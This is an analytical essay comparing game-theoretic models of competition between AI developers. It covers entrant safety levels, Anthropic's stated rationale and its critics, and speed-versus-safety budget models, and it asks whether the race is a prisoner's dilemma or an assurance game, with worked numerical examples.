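| enmity 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 24% | 59.3% |
| enmity 0 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 14% | 53.5% |
| always fully safe | 1.00 | 0.48 | 4% | 49.9% |

Surprisingly, the entrant with an enmity of 0 raises the risk by joining the race, even though it cares only about whether there is a disaster, not who wins.

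To see why, let $g$ again be the margin by which the entrant is safer than the incumbents. The entrant wins with probability $(1-g)^3/3$, and when it does, the winning system is safer by $g$ than it would otherwise have been. The expected gain in safety is therefore $g(1-g)^3/3$, which is largest when $g$ is a quarter. Beyond that margin, the entrant's lower chance of winning outweighs the extra safety it would bring.

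The entrant is right that it lowers the risk, given the incumbents' current level of safety. If it left the race and they kept their safety at 0.43, the risk would rise from 53.5 to 57 percent. But they are at 0.43 only because the entrant is competing with them, and without it they would be at 0.5. A company in this position could be right that, given its rivals' behavior, the world would be worse off if it won less often, and still have made the world more dangerous by entering.

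An entrant does less harm when there are more incumbents. One with an enmity of 0.5 adds 9.3 points to the risk if there are two incumbents, 4.2 if there are three and 2.3 if there are four. These numbers also depend on $\mu$. If $\mu$ were 2, two incumbents with an enmity of 1 would already be completely safe, so an entrant could not reduce the risk.

### The argument for joining the frontier

Anthropic briefly explains its reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants its AI models to have. The company believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, which it calls "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers less focused on safety.

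An earlier statement, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), emphasises research. Anthropic argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. It also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them will be able to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

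In the same statement, Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

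Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders expected to "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company. They thought other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published, good practices would attract the best staff, and published risk analyses would help the public oversee the industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

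Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

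### The objection that it adds a competitor

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, gives a fuller version of the charge. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there and left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. He believes Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and by helping Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation.

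In *Anthropic*, Matuschak had found a related gap in the company's 2023 statement, which did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or the incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face.

The calculations for a third team support this objection to the simplest version of Anthropic's argument. In the 2013 model, one of the teams always builds powerful AI, yet every entrant in the table that competes to win raises the risk above 50 percent. So the certainty that somebody will build the technology is not enough to justify joining the race. The justification depends on whether there would have been as many competitors without the cautious company.

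If the cautious company has an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk from 66.7 percent to 59.3 percent when it takes a place that an ordinary company would have filled, but raises it from 50 percent to 59.3 percent when nobody would have filled that place. Its entry lowers the risk on average only if the chance that an ordinary company would otherwise have entered is more than 56 percent. That threshold falls to 21 percent for an entrant with an enmity of 0. If the ordinary company enters as well, there are four teams and the risk is 70.9 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for three ordinary teams.

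Nobody can observe how many companies would be at the frontier if Anthropic had never existed. Several other well-funded developers are already there, which makes it less likely that Anthropic kept another one out, but also means that one more competitor matters less.

People who want a safer race can also work inside an existing company. If one of two incumbents changes its enmity to 0.5, the risk falls from 50 to 28 percent. If a third company with that enmity enters instead, the risk rises to 59 percent. Anthropic says its founding team had led the effort to train GPT-3, an earlier language model, so its founders had some experience working inside an incumbent. The race model doesn't cover whether they could have changed that company's preferences by staying.

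### Staying ahead of less careful rivals

Zarkesh is more worried about what happens after a cautious company enters. If its staff believe it is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

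The entrant with an enmity of 0 cares only about avoiding a disaster, but it also sets its safety level relative to its rivals'. Against two incumbents, its best choice is 0.25 above their safety level, whatever that level is. If they are at 0.5, it chooses 0.75, and if they drop to 0.2, it drops to 0.45.

Zarkesh also sees an incentive for Anthropic to think badly of competitors, because its case for pushing the frontier rests largely on not trusting others to lead. In the formula for enmity, a low opinion of rivals means a high $h$, which can cancel out a high $d$. The same applies to Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He may be right about what those states would do with AI, but this view still raises a developer's enmity towards them, and so increases the risks the developer is willing to take to beat them.

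Zarkesh credits Anthropic with making sacrifices for safety by letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. These choices show some preference for safety, but they don't show whether Anthropic's entry lowered the total risk.

### How much influence would make up for entry?

The calculations so far leave out the Race to the Top, because their entrant affects its rivals' choices only by competing with them. Amodei claims that a cautious company also changes what its rivals want to do, or at least what their staff and customers demand of them. We can represent this as a fall in the incumbents' enmity.

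An entrant with an enmity of 0.5 would have to lower both incumbents' enmity from 1 to about 0.77 to return the risk to the original 50 percent. By the earlier formula, each incumbent would go from considering a disaster no worse than losing the race to considering it worse by about 29 percent of the prize. An entrant with an enmity of 0 would need to lower the incumbents' enmity only to about 0.93. In either case, lowering it further would make the race safer than if the entrant had stayed out.

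This requirement is moderate, and Anthropic may have met it. CA23 thinks the company's strategy is deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. However, if a rival adopts a practice that requires little sacrifice and helps it recruit, that does not show it would give up much of its chance of winning. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wonders whether job candidates name a practice partly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

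Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to lead the Race to the Top, and so induces others to join both races. He does not think the "top" is anywhere near safe enough to justify this, and he points out that a company can set an example from second place.

Amodei accepts part of this. He thinks the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The calculation with public capabilities gives another reason to prefer second place. Suppose two incumbents with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.3. If a cautious third company with an enmity of 0.5 enters with a capability of 0.6, the leader's safety stays at 0.3, whereas an ordinary company with the same capability would cut it to 0.2. If the cautious company enters with a capability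 of 0.9 instead, it leads by only 0.1, and the winner's safety falls to 0.1.

A company a little behind the frontier can still do much of the research that Anthropic described in 2023, because that research needs large models but not the largest ones. How far behind the company can fall before the research gets worse is an empirical question. In 2023, Anthropic said that safety-conscious researchers must not end up "far behind the frontier".

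The 2013 model leaves out two things that matter to this argument. It omits safety research that every team can use, which would make the whole field safer and so favours entry. It also doesn't represent when AI arrives, so it omits the harm of AI arriving sooner, which counts against entry. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's presence has brought those levels closer, it has used up some of the time that Amodei now wants to gain.

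## Do rivals slow down, ignore a cautious developer or speed up?

In the 2013 model, a team that can't tell who is ahead takes more care in response to a cautious rival. In two 2026 papers, one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and one by Gan, developers also choose how soon AI arrives. The papers differ on how rivals react when one developer holds back.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

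In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to reach AGI first. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival. A more fragmented industry puts more resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

A small example with made-up numbers has the same trade-off. It is simpler than their model, but it shows how their main results can arise. Suppose each firm spends a fraction $x$ of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability $x$. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Firm $i$'s expected payoff is

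$$u_i=\frac{x_i(1-x_i)-\sum_j x_j^2}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

If the firm raises $x_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the top of the fraction grows by $(1-4x_i)\varepsilon$ and the bottom by $\varepsilon$. This pays only while $1-4x_i$ is larger than the fraction itself, so the firm stops at

$$x_i=\frac{1-u_i}{4}.$$

The more the race is worth to a firm, the less it spends on speed. With $n$ identical firms, each spends $(n-1)/(3n-1)$ of its resources on speed.

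| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Each firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −0.14 |

In this example, firms race at an expected loss when there are more than three of them, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size. With four firms, each has an expected payoff of −0.09 from racing but would do worse by dropping out. The other three would cut their spending on speed from 27 to 25 percent, but the firm that dropped out would still face a 25 percent chance of disaster and could no longer win, so its expected payoff would be −0.25.

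This gives firms a selfish reason to want rules. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that companies calling for industry-wide regulation need not be showing public-minded restraint, because common constraints also relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely once AGI arrives if the market is below the critical size, and more likely if the market is larger. The same happens in the example if firms care about delay. Because extra resources end the race sooner, they make a valuable race more valuable and a harmful race more harmful, so firms in a small market have more to protect and firms in a crowded market have less. Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number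 of competitors with support for those that remain.

### What one firm's commitment does

Suppose two firms, A and B, each spend 20 percent of their resources on speed, and A then binds itself to spend only 10 percent. B now wins more often, and when it loses, it loses to a safer system. This makes the race worth more to B, so B cuts its own spending on speed to 15.5 percent. The risk of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent. It would have fallen only to 17 percent if B had not reacted.

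B's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.38, and A's rises from 0.20 to 0.22 even though A now wins only 39 percent of the time. As UChicago Harris describes, one company's convincing commitment to caution can leave all the competitors better off.

The commitment has to bind A, however, because once B is at 15.5 percent, A would do best by going back to 18 percent. B would then speed up, and both would gradually return to 20 percent.

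A firm has less influence when it has more rivals. With three firms, each starts with its spending on speed at 25 percent. If one halves its spending, the other two cut theirs only to 22.5 percent, and the risk falls from 25 to about 20 percent. A rule that halved everyone's spending would lower the risk to 12.5 percent, so the single firm achieves 37 percent of the reduction the rule would. With two firms, it achieves two thirds. Halving also leaves the cautious firm slightly worse off when there are three firms, while a smaller cut, to 20 percent, leaves it slightly better off. So even in a model where rivals always slow down in response, a self-interested firm would commit to only modest restraint.

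### A cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a government project that enters the race and puts safety first. According to their abstract, such a project can improve welfare in some environments, and UChicago Harris adds that it could encourage private firms to be more careful.

We can add to the example a public project that never causes a disaster and is as fast as a firm spending a fifth of its resources on speed. The project needs more resources than the private firms to do this. With two private firms, adding the project lowers the risk of disaster from 20 to 15 percent, but the firms raise the share of their resources spent on speed from 20 to 22 percent. With four, the risk falls from 27 to 23 percent, and the firms reduce that share slightly, from 27.3 to 26.8 percent.

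The two cases differ because of the critical market size. When the race has a positive value for private firms, the public project takes some of that value away, so they have less to protect. When there are so many firms that they expect racing to leave them worse off, losing to a safe project is better for them than their previous prospects. In both cases, most of the improvement comes from the project's own safe wins. The always-safe entrant in the 2013 model rarely won because its safety made it slower.

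### When only the most reckless player counts

A year before Polborn's joint paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analysed a race in which a cautious player has no effect on the risk, because the risk depends only on the most powerful system. Each player decides how much power to allow its system, and a system that exceeds some threshold, which nobody knows in advance, causes a catastrophe that hits everyone.

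If player $i$ allows its system power $x_i$, its chance of winning when there is no catastrophe is

$$\frac{x_i^\alpha}{\sum_j x_j^\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much an advantage in power matters. With two players and $\alpha=1$, a player whose system is half as powerful as its rival's wins one time in three instead of one time in two. The world is no safer than if it had matched its rival, so matching is always better.

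Polborn proves that in any equilibrium in which players do not randomise, they all choose the same power, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The power they can settle on depends only on the player that values winning most relative to avoiding a catastrophe. If $\alpha$ is large enough, every player removes all restrictions, even if they all value winning very little. But the model can have several equilibria, and if the players move one after another, they reach the safest one.

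In this model, players are less reckless when there are more of them. When the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, a race between two players is the most dangerous. A small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many players, and adding another system that is no more powerful than the rest adds no danger. By contrast, in the 2026 model, an industry with more firms devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

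Polborn's assumption fits a danger that a single unrestricted system can trigger, such as the ignition of the atmosphere. It fits less well if each developer's system adds its own chance of disaster, as Gan assumes, because one developer's caution then removes at least that developer's share of the risk.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, a fixed 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. A lab that does less capability research reaches each new level of capability later, which gives safety research more time to make that level less dangerous, but the lab also spends longer exposed to the risk at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra safety knowledge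 outweighs the longer exposure, so slower development is safer.

A catastrophe would leave every lab with nothing. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize worth $\Pi$. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize, but arriving first does not guarantee it.

To work out when a lab would accept a delay, Gan calculates the value of a month. This is the amount by which one more month of development lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. A racing lab accepts the extra month only if its value is at least

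$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $N$ is the number of labs, three in Gan's scenario.
- $r$ is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. It is the cost of receiving the same payoff a month later.
- $\kappa$ measures how strongly the prize depends on speed. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent.
- $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, $\Pi/(\Pi+NB)$. Gan assumes that it is a half, so the prize is worth three times $B$.

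If one lab delays by a month and the other two do not, its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points from one third, which lowers its expected stake by 2.5 percent. Discounting adds a loss of 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. But the lab's delay reduces the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three would. The lab therefore gains by waiting only if a month's delay by all three is worth more than three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

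Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so nobody's chance of winning changes and everyone gets the whole reduction in hazard. The month is then worth taking if its value is above 0.25 percent. The racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high.

In Gan's scenario, the three racing labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months, and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three took one more month, the chance would fall to about 73 percent. If they all followed the common rule that is best for the labs themselves, each would spend 0.06 percent of its computing power on capability research and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

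### One lab slows down and two do not

Gan then has one of the three labs cut its research share while the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab is restrained | Risk if the rule binds all three | Share of the rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
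| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even if the restrained lab nearly stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained lab's own cuts. Each lab creates a third of the industry's hazard, so the restrained lab removes nearly a third of the total whatever the others do. By Gan's formulas, this alone would lower the risk from 75 to 61 percent, and the rivals' slowdown would lower it by only about 4 more points.

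Rivals respond so little because they still compete with each other. Once the restrained lab is out of contention, each of the other two has a nearly even chance of winning the prize, and a month's head start over the other is still valuable. The minimum value of a month at which they would accept a delay falls only from 8.3 percent to about 7.5 percent.

The restrained lab ends up worse off despite this improvement, and its rivals get most of the benefit. Its chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of surviving, while each rival's roughly doubles.

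A modest common rule leads to lower risk than one lab delaying itself by more than four years. Among rules that delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the best would have each lab spend 7.7 percent of its computing power on research. The risk would then be 47 percent, 10 points lower than when the one lab delays itself.

### When restraint makes rivals speed up

One lab's restraint improves every rival's chance of winning, which gives each rival a reason to speed up and a reason to slow down. A head start changes a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is even, so a rival whose chance rises from a third towards a half gains more from each month it saves. But its expected payoff is also larger, and it would lose all of it in a catastrophe, so it has more reason to be careful.

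Gan works out which reason is stronger when the labs start out identical and one of them slows down slightly. The rivals slow down too if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B}>N(N-2),$$

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

| Labs | Rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than | Equivalent share of everything at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 times $B$ | 50% |
| 4 | 8 times $B$ | 67% |
| 5 | 15 times $B$ | 75% |

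When a developer with only one rival becomes more cautious, the rival always slows down. The rival starts with an even chance of winning, so improving that chance does not make speed more effective. It slows down because it has more at stake. With more labs, each starts with a smaller chance, so improving that chance does make speed more effective. A rival then slows down only if the prize is large enough for its larger stake to outweigh this effect.

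Suppose three labs are racing for a prize worth as much as the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If one lab's restraint raises a rival's chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent, the rival's proportional gain from arriving earlier grows by about 3 percent, so it speeds up slightly. If the restrained lab drops out, the rival's chance rises to 50 percent, and its proportional gain returns to its original level. A small amount of restraint can therefore speed rivals up more than a large amount.

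Gan's baseline is on the boundary, with three labs and a prize of three times $B$, so small amounts of restraint have no effect on rivals and larger amounts make them slow down. This follows from assuming that the prize makes up half the total stake, and Gan has no evidence to settle that figure. The direction of the rivals' response depends on $\pi$ alone, but the scenario fixes only the product of $\kappa$ and $\pi$. A large prize that depends weakly on speed gives labs the same reason to race as a small one that depends on it strongly.

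The size of the response is less sensitive to this assumption. Suppose we change the prize, adjust $\kappa$ so that the labs still begin at 50 percent research, and then remove one of the three from contention. If the prize is worth the same as $B$, the value of a month at which the other two accept a delay is 8.3 percent, as before. It falls to 6.4 percent if the prize is everything and $B$ is worth nothing, and rises to about 9.2 percent if the prize is tiny. All three values are at least 25 times as high as the 0.25 percent that applies under a common rule.

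### Why the two papers lead to different conclusions

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms expect enormous value from being first. The equivalent in Gan's model is a very large prize compared with $B$, and rivals slow down in that case too. The models' predictions differ in direction mainly when labs have a valuable business to keep whether or not they win, and when there are several labs.

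The models also treat a catastrophe differently. In Gan's model, it leaves a lab with nothing, just as losing everything in business would. A safer rival then raises a lab's chance of surviving by the same proportion whatever research share the lab chooses, so the best choice stays the same. One lab's restraint can affect the others only through the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes the danger of a catastrophe in every player's payoff, where it cancels out when players decide when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe does not deter them. But if a catastrophe is worse than losing, as it is for firms that race at a negative expected value, a safer rival makes losing less bad and gives a firm less reason to gamble on winning.

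Caution also means something different in the two models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that slows down moves resources into safety, so its system is safer if it wins. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down moves resources to serving customers, while safety research stays at 5 percent and benefits only from the extra time. Neither model includes rivals that watch each other and react as the race goes on. Such reactions could make restraint more or less effective.

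UChicago Harris compares a race in which one firm commits to caution with a race in which nobody does, and finds in favour of commitment. Gan compares one firm's commitment with a rule that binds every lab, and by that standard commitment looks weak. The three-firm example is consistent with both views, since rivals slow down but the cautious firm achieves only 37 percent of what a common rule would. This is close to Gan's 27 percent, although the two models have little in common.

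### How much weight Gan's numbers can bear

Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. The 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets $\kappa$ so that this is their best choice. The 8.3 percent figure is therefore the one needed to explain a race at that speed, and nobody has measured how much labs value a head start.

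Lower risk narrows the gap between racing and coordination. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing lab accepts a month's delay when its value is 1.7 percent, about seven times the value required under a common rule. The common rule would lower the risk from 25 to 4 percent. Gan reports the test of one lab's restraint only for the 75 percent case.

The scenario cannot arise if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of $\kappa$ then makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of catastrophic risk between 5 and 10 percent, though Gan argues that the risk should be higher for a takeoff at full speed than for AI in general.

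Slower development is safer only because safety research progresses during the extra months. Without that progress, the delay would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's calibration, labs would not slow down even under a common rule.

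## Is competition between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond to caution by adjusting their speed. Most public arguments about an AI race use a simpler model in which each developer either races or paces, meaning that it advances capability no faster than safety work can keep up. In this simpler model, the effect of one developer's caution depends on how its rival ranks the four possible outcomes.

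### One cautious developer in three games

In the tables below, the number before the comma is developer A's payoff and the number after it is developer B's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays more whatever the other developer does.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A firmly commits to pacing, B gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing, so B races and A gets nothing. B would also have raced if A had raced, so the commitment lowers A's payoff by 2 points without changing B's behaviour.

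In an assurance game, racing against a pacer pays 3 instead of 5.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is cautious, B now does better by being cautious too. But if each expects the other to race, both race, and neither gains by becoming cautious alone. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

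In chicken, joint racing is the worst outcome for both developers.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A races | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B expects A to race, it paces, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. If it knows that A will pace, it races and gets 5. A's caution therefore leads B to race, though A still does better than if both had raced.

Usually A can't be sure what B will do. Let $p$ be the probability A gives to B pacing. In the assurance game, A expects $4p$ from pacing and $3p+2(1-p)=2+p$ from racing, so it paces if $p$ is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects $2+3p$ from racing, which is more than $4p$ for any probability, so it races whatever it believes about B. In chicken, A expects $2+2p$ from pacing and $5p$ from racing, so it paces only if $p$ is below 2/3, because racing becomes more attractive relative to pacing as B becomes more likely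 to pace.

In the assurance game, joint pacing is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose a single racer spoils joint pacing, the payoffs stay the same, and each rival decides independently. For pacing to be A's better choice, A must then be about 82 percent confident that each rival will pace if there are two, or about 90 percent if there are four.

### Five factors that make cooperation easier

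Askell and colleagues write about companies, and they make the same comparison for any payoffs. Let $a$ be the payoff from joint pacing, $b$ from pacing against a racer, $c$ from racing against a pacer, and $d$ from joint racing. In an assurance game, where $a$ is larger than $c$ and $d$ is larger than $b$, a company paces if

$$p>\frac{d-b}{(d-b)+(a-c)}.$$

They use this comparison to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust (a high $p$), a larger shared upside (a higher $a$), lower exposure to a rival that doesn't reciprocate (a higher $b$), a smaller advantage from betraying a cooperative rival (a lower $c$), and a worse shared downside (a lower $d$). In the assurance game above, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction given lowers the required belief from 67 to 50 percent.

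In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these one-point changes is enough to make cooperation the better choice for a company with any doubt about its rival. Askell and colleagues point out that, in general, whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

They define a collective action problem as one in which all companies would gain from cooperating, but each believes that defecting is in its interest, given what it expects the others to do. This covers both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which the players distrust each other, and they don't claim that AI development is one or the other. They consider it an open question whether an AI race will produce such a problem, and how bad it would be.

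The payoffs can also change. Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, despite the value of reaching the market early, because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for their makers.

They also describe how one company's caution can make cooperation harder. If a company thinks AI is more dangerous than its rivals do, it expects them to be more tempted to race, and it expects more harm if they get ahead. Both beliefs make it more reluctant to pace without assurances.

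### A safety preference can change the game

The two-developer example from the beginning, with its prize of 100, is a prisoner's dilemma if a developer loses only the prize in a disaster. If both developers also count a disaster as an extra loss of between 12.5 and 200, it becomes an assurance game. If the extra loss is above 200, each developer is careful whatever the other does.

Between those limits, a developer with a stronger safety preference needs less trust in its rival. It must be about 86 percent confident if it counts a disaster as an extra loss of 20, 50 percent at a loss of 50, and 22 percent at a loss of 100.

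If only A counts an extra loss, both still go fast, as before. But B needs to count an extra loss of only slightly more than 12.5, an eighth of the prize, to be careful when it is certain that A will be.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar mixture in their model, where joint racing and joint pacing are both stable over a range of risk.

### RAND's condition for acceleration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American policy research organisation RAND, models two countries, not companies. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. Being first is worth $F$ and being second $S$. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability $x$, which is below a half. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by $c$ because of the added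 risk.

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does if

$$(0.5-x)(F-S)>c.$$

The left side is the increase in a country's chance of being first, multiplied by the value of being first. If $F$ is 100, $S$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.2, the left side is 24. With these values, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if $c$ is below 24 and, despite the report's title, an assurance game if $c$ is above 24.

Joint acceleration stays an equilibrium however large $c$ is, because a country that joins a race its rival has already started adds no danger. Its own acceleration adds to the danger only if the rival would have held back. It should therefore hold back if

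$$p>\frac{(0.5-x)(F-S)}{c}.$$

With a gain of 24, a country needs to be two thirds confident in its rival if $c$ is 36, but only 10 percent confident if $c$ is 240.

These results depend on the assumption that one accelerating country creates the whole risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. The table shows how it would change, with the gain from racing held at 24. A country that races against a pacer weighs that gain against the share of the danger that one racer creates, and a country that joins an existing race weighs it against the rest.

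| Cost if both race | Share of it that one racer creates | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 | 100% | assurance game |
| 60 | 50% | pacing is better whatever the rival does |
| 60 | 20% | chicken |

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it requires the slower country to be more likely to finish first. The last row shows that chicken can also arise when most of the danger comes from the second racer. That is plausible if a developer with a comfortable lead takes its time and cuts corners only when someone is close behind. A pacing developer would then encourage its rival to race, but the result would still be safer than if both raced.

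If each racer adds the same amount of danger, a developer's choice doesn't depend on what it believes its rival will do. It races if its gain from racing is larger than the danger it adds, and paces otherwise.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn returns on their AI in the meantime. Joint pacing can then be stable even if the gain from racing is larger than $c$. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, a gain of 24 and a cost of 15, joint pacing is stable if each country earns over 1 more per round by pacing alongside its rival than by racing alone. Companies would find this condition harder to meet, because they sell the systems they build and a faster developer probably earns more before AGI arrives.

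### Does shared ruin deter anyone?

David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even an enormous catastrophe would not make two rival states hold back. In the simplest case, where the winner takes everything, the first state to deploy AGI pays an investment cost $I$. With probability $\pi$, the AGI is safe and worth $V$ to that state. Otherwise, both states suffer a disaster worth $-D$. The leader and the follower expect

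$$L=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=-(1-\pi)D.$$

The disaster term cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If $\pi$ is 0.5, $I$ is 10 and $D$ is 100, leading is better than following whenever $V$ is above 20, but the leader expects a gain only if $V$ is above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", in which states race to deploy at an expected loss. If $V$ is 60, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50. A worse disaster makes the region wider. Doubling $D$ raises the upper limit from 120 to 220 and leaves the lower limit at 20.

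The algebra is correct, but the comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to both, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and expects −40. With $V$ at 60, a state that expects its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −30 by deploying. If it expects its rival to deploy, it gets −50 by waiting and −40 by trying to deploy first. This is an assurance game, and a state does better by waiting if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to wait.

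The same is true throughout the suicide region, because a state there would rather deploy than be beaten but would rather nobody deployed at all. In the example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when $V$ is between 120 and 220, and above 220 both states would rather race to deploy than both wait. A worse catastrophe can therefore make joint restraint possible. If $V$ is 150, the states face a prisoner's dilemma when $D$ is 100 and an assurance game when $D$ is 200.

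Tan argues that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the states in his model are already racing and treat the rival's acceleration as the default. This amounts to setting $p$ close to zero. That may be accurate, but it is an assumption about how rivals behave, and the cancellation doesn't prove it.

Which game developers are playing also matters for policy. Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, to achieve little for the same reason. In an assurance game, an agreement can work by changing what each side expects the other to do, even if the payoffs stay the same. A warning shot that makes both sides fear a disaster more also reduces how much each must trust the other before it will pause.

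Tan has a stronger argument about developers that think they are safer than their rivals. If a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability $\pi_{self}$ and its rival's with a lower probability $\pi_{rival}$, leading becomes more attractive by

$$D(\pi_{self}-\pi_{rival}),$$

which Tan calls the saviour premium. With $D$ at 100 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the premium is 10. That covers the whole investment, so the state would rather deploy first than follow however small the prize, as long as it was worth something. The more a developer fears a disaster and distrusts its rivals' precautions, the more reason it has to race. Although the players in his model are states, Tan's examples are the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified competing partly by the need for a better alternative to the others.

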